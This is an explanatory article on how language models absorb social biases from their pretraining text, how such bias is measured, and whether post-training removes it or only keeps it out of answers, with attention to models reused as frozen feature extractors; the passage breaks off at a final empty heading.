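# Bias inherited by language models from their training text, and whether it carries over when the model is reused frozen

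## What is a frozen language model, and what does bias mean here?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. It learns from a very large body of human writing, called the pretraining corpus, and can pick up the stereotypes and gaps in that writing along with grammar and facts. Developers often reuse such a model without having it generate text. They feed it a text, collect the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, and pass those numbers to a classifier, a search engine, an image generator or a robot's controller. If they leave the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) unchanged, the model is frozen. Researchers disagree about how much of the corpus's bias reaches the decisions of such systems, partly over the facts and partly because they compare different kinds of reuse and mean different things by "bias".

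### From a text to a vector

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a starting vector, or list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using that vector and those of other tokens, so "bank" gets different vectors in sentences about rivers and loans. In GPT-type models, a token draws only on the tokens before it. A final step turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. During pretraining, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that token more likely. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) put the size of pretraining corpora at hundreds of millions to trillions of tokens.

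The model produces words only in its final step. A system that uses the model as a feature extractor skips that step and keeps the vectors computed before it. The vector that represents a word, document or image is called its embedding. Older methods such as GloVe give each word a single embedding of about 300 numbers, regardless of the sentence it appears in. Researchers developed the standard measure of bias on these older embeddings.

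A text of fifty tokens has fifty vectors at every layer, but a classifier usually needs only one. Reducing them to one is called pooling. The developer can take the last token's vector, the average of all the vectors, or the largest value at each position within the vectors. Next-word training does not prepare any of these to summarise a text, as *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out for the last token. One remedy is to prompt the model for the sentence in one word and read the vector where that word would come. Another is to read a different layer; the same paper cites a comparison over 32 tasks in which middle layers often beat the final one. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), averaging did consistently better than the other pooling methods. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), which also trained small added modules,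 found that the last token and the average were within 0.014 of each other on an accuracy score from 0 to 1, and each did better on one of two datasets.

A developer can also train the model further so that a single vector summarises the text. Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*, started from OpenAI's GPT models and trained them to give neighbouring passages from the internet similar vectors and unrelated passages dissimilar ones. Their largest model turns a text into a vector of 12,288 numbers. If a customer uses this model without altering it, it is also frozen, because the word refers only to how the model is reused, whatever training came before.

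### How a head learns while the model stays fixed

On top of the vectors sits a head, a small classifier or regression. The commonest is logistic regression. For a text with vector v it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b)),

where w holds one weight for each number in v, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability of, say, "good credit risk". Training adjusts w and b until p fits a set of labelled examples. It never touches the language model, which gives the same text the same vector before and after. The head can therefore use only what the vector already contains, but the labels determine which parts of it count.

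Reusing a frozen model can be simple. The system in *Unibuc* (2026), built to detect machine-written text, runs each document through a frozen copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. Four standard classifiers are trained on the last-layer vectors, and their majority vote decides the result. The original data can also be a table. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues, 2025) writes out each row of a census table as short statements ("sex is Male. age is 31."), extracts a vector from a frozen model and trains logistic regression to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000.

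### How much of the model changes

The ways of reusing a model differ in what training alters.

| Way of reuse | What training changes | What the system uses |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | Nothing | Distances between vectors |
| Frozen features with a head | The head | Vectors |
| Prompting | Nothing | The model's answer to a written instruction |
| Small added modules | A few new weights inside the model, and often a head | Altered vectors or answers |
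| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | Altered vectors or answers |

Similarity search ranks texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x| |y|). The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A search engine can compute the vectors of millions of documents once, store them, and then embed only each new query. Prompting also leaves the weights unchanged, but it relies on the model's answers, which depend on any later training in how to answer. The best-known kind of added module is LoRA, which trains small matrices alongside the original ones.

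Classifiers built on frozen features are less accurate than fully fine-tuned models, though often not by much. Neelakantan and colleagues used one of their embedding models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Giving each review the majority label of its 256 nearest neighbours was 93.3% accurate, and a linear head was 95.7% accurate, compared with 97.5% for the best fully fine-tuned system then known. The gap varies with the task. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients* (2026) reports 97.4% for a linear head and 97.7% for full fine-tuning on BBC news topics, but 87.9% and 94.2% on film reviews.

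*Natural Language Processing* (2026), a research manual, warns that results from frozen embeddings do not establish how a fine-tuned model behaves. Much of the research on bias uses fine-tuned models, and its results do not establish how a frozen model behaves either. This is true even when the two methods are similarly accurate.

### Bias, unfairness and harm

Bias here means a measurable difference between groups of people, either in what a model associates with them or in how a system treats them. This definition deliberately leaves out fairness, so measuring a difference comes first, and judging whether it is unfair is a separate step that needs its own argument. Gallegos and colleagues instead define social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes arising from "historical and structural power asymmetries". That is closer to what people object to, but no one can identify it from a set of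 vectors alone.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) collect cases in which treating groups alike is a mistake. The compulsory draft in the United States applies only to men. An American shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jews. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that they reviewed, 32 count any difference between groups as a fault, so a model that ignores group membership could get a perfect score on them. They also separate questions about how the world is from questions about how it should be, and observe that many benchmarks don't make clear which kind they test. A link between "woman" and "shopping" may be harmful in a model's output, but a system that has to recognise stereotypes needs it.

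Intrinsic bias is stereotyped association in the pretrained model itself. Extrinsic bias is a difference between groups in the results of an application built on the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes intrinsic biases as latent, meaning that a researcher can measure them directly in the model, but they do harm only once somebody adapts the model and uses it.

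That harm comes in two kinds. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a resource, such as a job or a loan. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that representational harms often contribute to allocative ones and can also do damage in their own right. Arzaghi and colleagues link intrinsic bias with representational harm and extrinsic bias with allocative harm. This pairing is a useful rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. Gallegos and colleagues cite search systems that return more documents about masculine concepts than feminine ones for queries that mention no gender. This bias is extrinsic because it appears in the application's results, but the harm is representational because no one is denied a resource.

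### Measuring association in the model

The standard measure of intrinsic bias is the word embedding association test of Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words. The test takes two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For each target word w it computes

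s(w, A, B) = (average of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (average of cos(w, b) over all b in B).

A positive score means that w lies closer to A. The effect size is then

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

Suppose that X is {engineer, scientist}, Y is {nurse, librarian}, A is a list of male words and B a list of female words, and that an invented model gives these average cosines:

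| Word | With male words | With female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| scientist | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| nurse | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| librarian | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

The average of s is 0.10 over X and −0.10 over Y, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.122, so d is about 1.63. The maximum value of d is 2, which occurs when all words within each set have the same score and the two sets' scores differ.

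A large d can still be an accident of the word list. To check for this, the test divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original. Four words allow six such splits, and only the original one reaches 0.20, so chance alone would produce the result one time in six, and real tests need longer lists. Caliskan and colleagues also stress that the test's subjects are words, not people, so its effect sizes do not mean the same thing as those of the psychological test.

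For models whose vectors depend on context, researchers either put the words into nearly empty sentences ("This is ...") or sample many sentences containing them and compute a distribution of effect sizes. Gallegos and colleagues report that the results can change with the sentence template, the word list and the choice of vector, so a single score reflects these choices as well as the model.

### Measuring differences in decisions

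Measuring extrinsic bias requires data on outcomes. In the following invented example, a lender's system approves or rejects 200 loan applicants, and someone later learns which of them would have repaid.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| of these, approved | 48 (80%) | 28 (70%) |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| of these, approved | 8 (20%) | 9 (15%) |
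| All approved | 56 (56%) | 37 (37%) |

The demographic parity gap is the difference in approval rates, 0.56 − 0.37 = 0.19. American employment law has a related rule of thumb that every group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes this rule as a weaker version of demographic parity. Here the ratio is 0.37/0.56, or 66%, so the system would fail.

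The equalized odds gap compares people with the same true outcome. The approval rates differ by 0.10 among those who would repay and by 0.05 among those who would default. Some authors report the larger figure, 0.10. Arzaghi and colleagues add the two, which would give 0.15, so numbers from different papers are not always comparable.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed, and the table shows why. A lender with perfect foresight would approve only the reliable borrowers, 60 in Group 1 and 40 in Group 2. Its parity gap would be 0.20, slightly worse than the fallible system's, but its equalized odds gap would be zero. A lender that approved 50 reliable borrowers in Group 1 and 50 people picked at random in Group 2 would have a parity gap of zero, even though it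 would approve 83% of the reliable borrowers in Group 1 and about half of those in Group 2.

Equalized odds also has a weakness, because it assumes the recorded outcome is correct. If the recorded outcomes are a manager's ratings instead of repayments, a system that exactly reproduces an unfair manager's ratings has a gap of zero. This unfairness in the labels is called label bias, and it would exist even without a language model.

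### Two links from corpus to decision

Bias in a pretraining corpus can affect an applicant only if two conditions hold. Training on the text must leave measurable associations in the model's vectors, and those associations must change what the downstream system does. The bias transfer hypothesis is the claim that a pretrained model's intrinsic bias carries over into the systems built from it. A strong association score is evidence only for the first condition.

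A gap in the finished system does not establish the second link either, because the gap may come from the data used to train the head. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can differ in their causes, and in how fair we would judge them, yet produce identical statistics on predictions, outcomes and groups, so no test using only those statistics can tell them apart. To trace a gap to the model, an experimenter has to change the model and hold the task data fixed. Freezing the model makes that comparison cleaner, because training the head cannot then change the model's vectors.

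## Do language models take on the biases of their training text?

The evidence that language models take on bias from their training text is much stronger than the evidence that this bias carries through to decisions made with the models. It begins with the word embedding association test, which Caliskan and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2017. They ran the test on word vectors that a purely statistical program had learned from web pages, and it reproduced a range of associations that psychologists had already measured in people. Some were harmless, such as a stronger link to pleasantness for flowers than for insects. Others concerned race and gender. A few accurately reflected how many women work in an occupation or have a given first name. No programmer had entered these associations, so the text was the obvious source.

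That inference went from the vectors back to the text. To measure how much of a bias passes from the text to the model, researchers need access to both, but most companies keep their training text secret. Recent work therefore relies on a few families of models whose developers also published the training text, mainly OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI.

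### Women and men in the corpus and in the output

In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the gender of workers in Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens, with their gender in text that OLMo 7B generated after training on it. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted how often the occupation appeared in the same sentence as female words ("she", "her") or male ones ("he", "him"). Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%.

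They then had the models continue 23 openings, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", under four sampling settings. They collected 50 responses per occupation for each combination of opening and setting. The three models were the base model, which had only been pretrained, and two post-trained versions of it. They did not count texts that mentioned both genders or neither.

Women's share of each occupation in the base model's output correlated strongly with their share in the corpus, whatever the opening or sampling setting. In the post-trained versions the correlation was only moderate. The overall level moved as well:

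| | Women's share, compared with the corpus | Distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | – | 0.25 |
| OLMo 7B (base) | −8.5 points | 0.35 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | +10.5 points | 0.21 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | +27.1 points | 0.25 |

The last column runs from 0, for half women and half men, to 0.5, for one gender only. It doesn't show which gender is over-represented, so Dolma and the Instruct model get the same score even though women are scarce in Dolma and over-represented in the Instruct model. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which post-training raises the number of women across occupations but the base model's occupational stereotypes persist.

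Thaler and colleagues say the base model's shift amplifies the corpus's bias. That is true of the under-representation of women, but less clearly of stereotypes. A model that exaggerated stereotypes would lower women's share in male jobs and raise it in female ones. In the base model, women's share fell in 21 of 22 sectors, including personal care (down 5.6 points), which covers nannies and hairdressers. It rose only in cleaning, by 2.7 points. The falls were largest in farming, fishing and forestry (15.7 points) and in repair work (14.1 points), so there is some exaggeration, but most of the shift is a general move towards men. Part of the shift could also come from the comparison itself, since the corpus sentences deal with every kind of subject, while the model's texts all start from a single worker.

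### A bias that appears early

Researchers can track bias during training by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers save along the way. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined over 780 checkpoints, mostly with two benchmarks. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same claim about young people. StereoSet has 2,106 similar items. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length.

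In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, the bias score rose most steeply within the first 130,000 training steps, about 7% of pretraining. In an early run with closely spaced checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score was 46% before training, 54% after 5,000 steps and 56% after 10,000. After the early rise, the overall scores stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining and post-training, though some types of bias shifted slightly.

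The untrained model had seen no text, yet it scored 21% on the pairs about religion and 27% on those about sexual orientation, presumably because of the length and spelling of the sentences. This makes it doubtful that 50%, the intended neutral score, indicates no preference. A trained model that scores 40% on religion is therefore not free of stereotypes, and the change in score during training is more informative than the final score.

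The bias score rose alongside general language ability. Across 40 checkpoints, CrowS-Pairs scores correlated at 0.90 with performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. This is weak evidence that the two have a common origin, because any two quantities that rise early and then flatten will correlate.

### Stereotypes and neighbouring words

A more specific test is whether the stereotypes in the model match those in its own corpus. Yahia and colleagues measured the corpus with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

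PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ].

One of their examples is the sentence "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", which they pair with the same sentence about "diligent" people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus of a billion words contains "Italy" 100,000 times, "lazy" 20,000 times and "diligent" 10,000 times. "Lazy" occurs within 40 words of "Italy" 320 times, and "diligent" 80 times. The PMI with "Italy" is then log₂ 160, or 7.3, for "lazy" and log₂ 80, or 6.3, for "diligent". Both values are high because many words occur within 40 words of each other by chance, but this raises both equally and doesn't affect the difference between them. The difference of 1 means that, allowing for how common each word is, "lazy" occurs near "Italy" twice as often as "diligent" does.

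Yahia and colleagues computed this difference for every benchmark item and compared it with the model's preference on the same item, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The two were not positively correlated before training. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant on both benchmarks in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, and in OLMo it lasted through post-training.

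This is better evidence than the finding that bias and fluency grow together, because it links particular stereotypes in the model to particular patterns in the text. But it does not show that those patterns caused the stereotypes. Writers who hold a stereotype may place two words close together and also express the same idea in many ways that counting neighbouring words would miss, and the model could have learned it from those.

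Word counts also don't show the attitude of a sentence. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, studied Common Crawl, the web archive behind many pretraining corpora. They point out that "white" and "racist" occur together both in reports of racist attacks and in sentences such as "Not every white person is racist". Their classifier judged over 20% of the sentences about white people to be negative, far more than for other racial groups. The imbalances in a corpus therefore don't always match familiar prejudices.

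### Changing the training text

To show that the text causes the bias, researchers have to change the text and train the model again. The developers of Pythia did this for gender in 2023, in work that Yahia and colleagues build on. They took partly trained models and completed the training on text in which feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. These models showed less gender stereotyping than those that finished training on the original text. Only the pronouns differed between the two runs, so changing them caused the reduction. The experiment covers only gender, and because it changed pronouns throughout the text, it does not show which kinds of sentence matter most.

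Yahia and colleagues extended the question to whole corpora. They also measured how much bias scores vary by chance, using ten versions of Pythia 410M that differ only in random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training texts. CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. Scores on the pairs about physical appearance differed by as much as 19 points, but there are only 72 such pairs, so this is a difference of 14 pairs.

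They then compared 25 models of a billion weights each, trained the same way, each on a different corpus. All 25 scored above 50% on both benchmarks, from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. The standard deviation across corpora was about one and a half times that across seeds. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models differ in size, but it suggests that the choice among ordinary web corpora has a modest effect on the overall score.

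Some of the individual changes are more revealing. Each score below has a margin of error of a little over two points either way.

| Change to the corpus | CrowS-Pairs (%) | StereoSet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.2 → 56.3 | 61.0 → 60.4 |
| Dolma 1.7 without Flan, a set of written tasks | 56.2 → 55.3 | 61.0 → 61.4 |
| Falcon+CC, best 10% by a quality filter | 56.1 → 59.8 | 61.7 → 63.7 |
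| DCLM-Baseline, best 10% by the same kind of filter | 59.2 → 57.3 | 61.9 → 62.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline, most educational 10% | 59.2 → 55.4 | 61.9 → 60.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline, most educational 3% | 59.2 → 52.0 | 61.9 → 60.0 |

Removing Reddit, a discussion site, from the training text left the overall scores almost unchanged. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both benchmarks, while race scores rose on one and fell on the other. Either the stereotyped associations are spread so widely through the corpus that no single source is essential, or the benchmarks are too coarse to detect the effect of removing one. The same uncertainty applies to the quality filter, which raised the CrowS-Pairs score for one corpus and lowered it for another.

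The educational filter had the clearest effect. Stricter filtering led to lower CrowS-Pairs scores, and the seven-point fall is too large to be explained by the choice of sentences in the benchmark. But each result comes from a single training run, this was the lowest score among 25 corpora, and StereoSet fell by only two points. Together, the pronoun experiment and these filters are good evidence that training text causes bias in the model, but they do not yet give developers a reliable way to reduce it. Udagawa and colleagues propose removing most of the negative sentences about each group. This cut the frequency of "supremacist" in sentences about white people to 19% of its former level, but they did not train a model on the filtered text.

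### Inside the base model and its post-trained version

Yahia and colleagues also looked at which internal vectors produce the bias, and whether post-training alters them. Their method, activation patching, needs three runs of each sentence. The clean run records the model's internal vectors and measures how much more probable the stereotyped sentence is than its counterpart. In the noisy run, random noise on the starting vector for the group word ("Italy") blurs the information about whom the sentence describes, and the preference shrinks. The patched run repeats the noisy one but puts back the clean vector at one position and layer. The importance of that position is the share of the lost preference that returns:

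share restored = (patched − noisy) / (clean − noisy).

For gender in OLMo 2 1B, the average preference, measured in log probability per token, was 0.241 in the clean run and 0.145 in the noisy run. Restoring the group word's vector after the first layer raised the preference to about 0.212, recovering 70% of the loss.

These figures also suggest a weakness in the benchmark. Blurring the group word with noise left 60% of the preference for the stereotyped sentence. The noise may have left some trace of the word, but part of the score probably arises because the stereotyped sentences contain more probable words, whichever group they describe.

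Yahia and colleagues compared a base model with its post-trained version by transplanting vectors from one to the other. The transplanted vectors restored the preference about as well as the model's own vectors. At the group word in the first layer, the share restored differed by at most 0.024 in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, for transplants in both directions. The strength of the preference changed more. For professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2, although the Llama change is within the margin of error.

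Post-training barely changed the weights, which makes the interchangeability of the base and post-trained versions less surprising. In Qwen2.5, corresponding weight matrices before and after post-training had a median cosine similarity of 0.9999. At least in models of this size, a developer who takes vectors from the post-trained version probably gets much the same associations as one who uses the base model.

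### Political leanings

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for political opinion. They used language models to sort samples of the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned either way, and left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. On eight policy issues, including migration and social welfare, the documents' stance had a correlation of 0.88 with that of the models' answers. Most base models already showed this correlation before post-training.

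*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) reports that C4, another web corpus, leans strongly progressive on social topics such as abortion and gender equality but is nearly balanced on economic ones. It also reports a correlation between the corpus and models' responses.

Both studies used language models as annotators, and any political lean in the annotator could distort the count. Ceron and colleagues checked theirs against human judgements of news articles and found that it missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than they report. A harder problem is that the political stances in their pretraining corpora were very similar. A model that matches its own corpus also matches the others, so the correlation cannot show that it learned its stance from the particular text it trained on. No one in this work changed the political content of the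 pretraining text and measured the effect, as the Pythia developers did with pronouns.

### Do models only mirror society?

Using labour statistics, Thaler and colleagues found that women are rarer in Dolma than in the American workforce, and rarer still in the base model's output. The model therefore does not simply mirror society, which weakens the argument that the fault lies with the world. The gap between the workforce and Dolma arises before any model is involved, because people write more about men. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies, for instance, are about women. The Instruct model overrepresents women instead, making them the majority in most occupations.

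The proportions of women are therefore wrong at every stage, but the ranking of sectors is partly preserved. Construction is heavily male in the workforce, the corpus and the base model, and it remains among the least female sectors after post-training. A model can thus indicate fairly well which of two jobs employs more women while giving poor estimates of how many women work in each.

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often 89 diseases appear near words for racial and gender groups in the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia. They then measured which group the models made most probable in sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America". They could compare the models' rankings of the groups with official American health statistics for 15 of the diseases, and found almost no correlation. The rankings of Pythia and Mamba, another family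 trained only on the Pile, were usually closer to the corpus than to the statistics, especially for gender.

The models' rankings did not match the corpus very closely either. The racial group they ranked first was often not the one mentioned most in the Pile. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, whereas in the corpus Indigenous people ranked second from last for 86 of the 89 diseases.

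The comparison probably overstates the models' errors. The health statistics give the number of cases per 10,000 people in each group, but the test sentence is about who most of the patients are. A disease can be most common among Indigenous Americans while most of its patients are white, because there are many more white Americans. Unlike PMI, the corpus counts aren't adjusted for how often each group appears in the text overall, and they can count "white blood cells" as a mention of white patients. These flaws in the counts may explain some of the poor match between model and corpus.

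Even a true association can be a bad basis for a decision about one person. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan argues against trying to sanitise language. He would rather "treat biases as part of the language" and have designers decide explicitly which ones a system may act on.

### From small open models to the largest systems

Yahia and colleagues tested no model larger than 13 billion weights. They compared corpora using models of one billion weights, and did the patching on models of 1 to 1.5 billion. The leading commercial systems are almost certainly far larger, and outsiders cannot repeat these comparisons on them without their training corpora. Those systems also begin by learning to predict text, so they very likely pick up some associations from it. Results from small models may not show how strong those associations are, because in Chen and colleagues' work on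 disease, larger models generally followed the corpus's pattern less closely than smaller ones.

A low score on a bias benchmark may mean only that the model cannot do the task. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, which uses multiple-choice questions. Many early checkpoints, and even the finished OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, tended to choose a particular answer letter regardless of the question. This can push the BBQ bias score close to zero in a model that shows clear bias on the sentence benchmarks.

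A further limitation for frozen models is that CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet compare sentence probabilities, which a feature extractor never computes. The patching experiments are more relevant because they show that the internal vectors carry the association, but they still measure its effect on predicted words.

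## Does later training remove the bias or only keep it out of the answers?

After pretraining, most developers put a model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and usually also to refuse requests to endorse a stereotype. This helps people who read the model's answers. A classifier built on the model's vectors never receives those answers, so it benefits only if post-training has also weakened the stereotyped associations inside the model. Yahia and colleagues found little sign of that in small models, where vectors from the base and post-trained versions were nearly interchangeable. Most other studies examine only the text that models produce, which is weaker evidence about the vectors.

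### Direct and indirect tests

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express when asked about a group, from implicit bias, which shows up in tasks that don't involve giving an opinion. Researchers now use both terms for language models to describe the kind of test, without assuming that a model has an unconscious mind.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests for racial bias indirectly, through dialect. The researchers gave 12 models tweets in African American English or Standardized American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each tweet into a prompt like "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and compared the probabilities of the adjectives that could come next. The top adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, such as "brilliant",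 when the prompt named African Americans, but all negative, such as "lazy", when it only quoted the dialect. The models also judged invented murder cases in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. They chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in Standardized American English.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, its predecessor trained without human feedback, to see what the feedback had changed. They measured favourability on a scale from −2 to 2.

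| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of stereotypes, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Favourability, race named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Strength of stereotypes, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the changes in the first two rows are statistically significant. With nine prompts per condition, the test could have missed a modest change in the dialect stereotypes, but it would probably have detected one as large as the change in the direct answers. These models are now old, but the result still matters for frozen reuse because a cover letter's vectors encode its author's dialect whether or not anyone mentions race.

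*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024, later published in PNAS) tested eight post-trained models for 21 stereotypes and found a similar gap. GPT-4 did well on direct tests. When BBQ questions gave too little information to answer, it said so 98% of the time. But when asked to write one of two group terms after each word in a list, in one run it paired "girl" with five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" with five of seven sciences. That scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, where 0 means no preference and 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype. With "black" and "white" it scored 1, pairing all eight unpleasant words with "black" and all eight pleasant ones with "white". Across the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes appeared.

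The researchers also asked models to make small decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. In GPT-4, an increase of 1 in the pairing score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.7. But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so the pairings it had just written could have influenced the choice. The bias was also weaker when GPT-4 judged one person at a time instead of comparing two.

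Bai and colleagues also measured bias in the embeddings of their prompts. It correlated with GPT-4's pairing score at 0.36 for single prompts and 0.72 for averages by category. But the embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, so the correlation shows that two models share a pattern. It doesn't show that GPT-4's own vectors still contain an association that no longer appears in its answers.

### What post-training changed in Llama 3

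In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by testing Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, so both versions had the same pretraining. When they asked whether "black" goes with negative words, guilt or weapons, the model's agreement fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. When they had the model pair the words itself, the share of pairings that put "black" with the negative item rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral. Taken at face value, the second result means that post-training made the implicit bias worse.

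But much of the rise seems to depend on "black" and "white" also being colours. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model chose the anti-Black pairing only 38.5% of the time, so it leaned in the opposite direction. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the model chose that pairing 93.6% of the time, almost as often as with no explanation.

Sun and colleagues looked for the same effect inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They used activation patching to copy the vector for "black" or "white" from a pairing prompt into a question asking whether a word referred to race or colour. The change in the probability of "color" minus the change for "race" was −0.02 in the base model and 0.19 in the post-trained one. Replacing the vectors with ones from a prompt explicitly about race cut the share of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. They conclude that the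 post-trained model tends to overlook race in ambiguous text, so what it learned about handling race doesn't take effect.

This suggests that post-training changes a model's processing well before the final step. However, each model interpreted its own vectors, so the change could lie partly in the layers that process them. The 91.4% is also weak evidence about job applications, where race is more likely to show through names, places and dialect than through the word "black".

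### Bias that returns without reasoning

Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeats the pairing test on 15 stereotypes, with and without this step.

| Model | Bias score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
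| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of that drop. The Claude row is better evidence because only a setting changed. Reasoning did not have the same effect on associations unrelated to people, such as the negative tone that "cause" has acquired from appearing near words like "damage". It seems to help some models recognise and avoid a stereotype while leaving the learned associations in place. A feature extractor usually reads a text once without reasoning, so the left-hand column is a closer guide to its bias, although that column still describes answers rather than extracted features.

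Refusals are also poor evidence that later training has removed a bias. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues found in *Silenced Biases* (2025) that refusals can conceal biased preferences, so a test that counts every refusal as fair can mislead.

### Stereotypes in recent models' stories

By 2026, direct tests could barely distinguish between leading models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 99.7% on BBQ. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) therefore had 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as a high income, and left the rest to the model. Other language models then recorded the character's religion, education, job and other attributes. The study measured the strength of each association by its lift, the ratio inside the PMI formula without the logarithm.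 If 2% of all characters were Jewish but 7% of rich characters were, the lift would be 3.5. *StereoTales* reports that lift for the association between being rich and being Jewish, which 10 of the 23 models produced. The researchers counted associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2, and asked 247 people in Britain which of them reinforced a harmful stereotype.

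All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash, alongside roughly 200 benign ones. Every model made non-binary characters disproportionately likely to work in the arts. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models' own ratings of harm correlated with human ratings at 0.62, yet every model produced associations that it had rated as harmful. An instruction forbidding stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but one encouraging diverse characters did not.

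Some of these associations, such as the one between low income and little schooling, are true of the world. The raters judged whether repeating them reinforces a stereotype, which is reasonable for fiction but doesn't measure accuracy. Le Jeune and colleagues also tested no base models, so they can't say how many associations post-training had already removed. Their result does show that post-training has mostly kept stereotypes out of replies to direct questions but not out of the stories the models write. A reader who sees one harmless-looking story at a time has no way to notice them.

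### Measuring the answer and the vectors together

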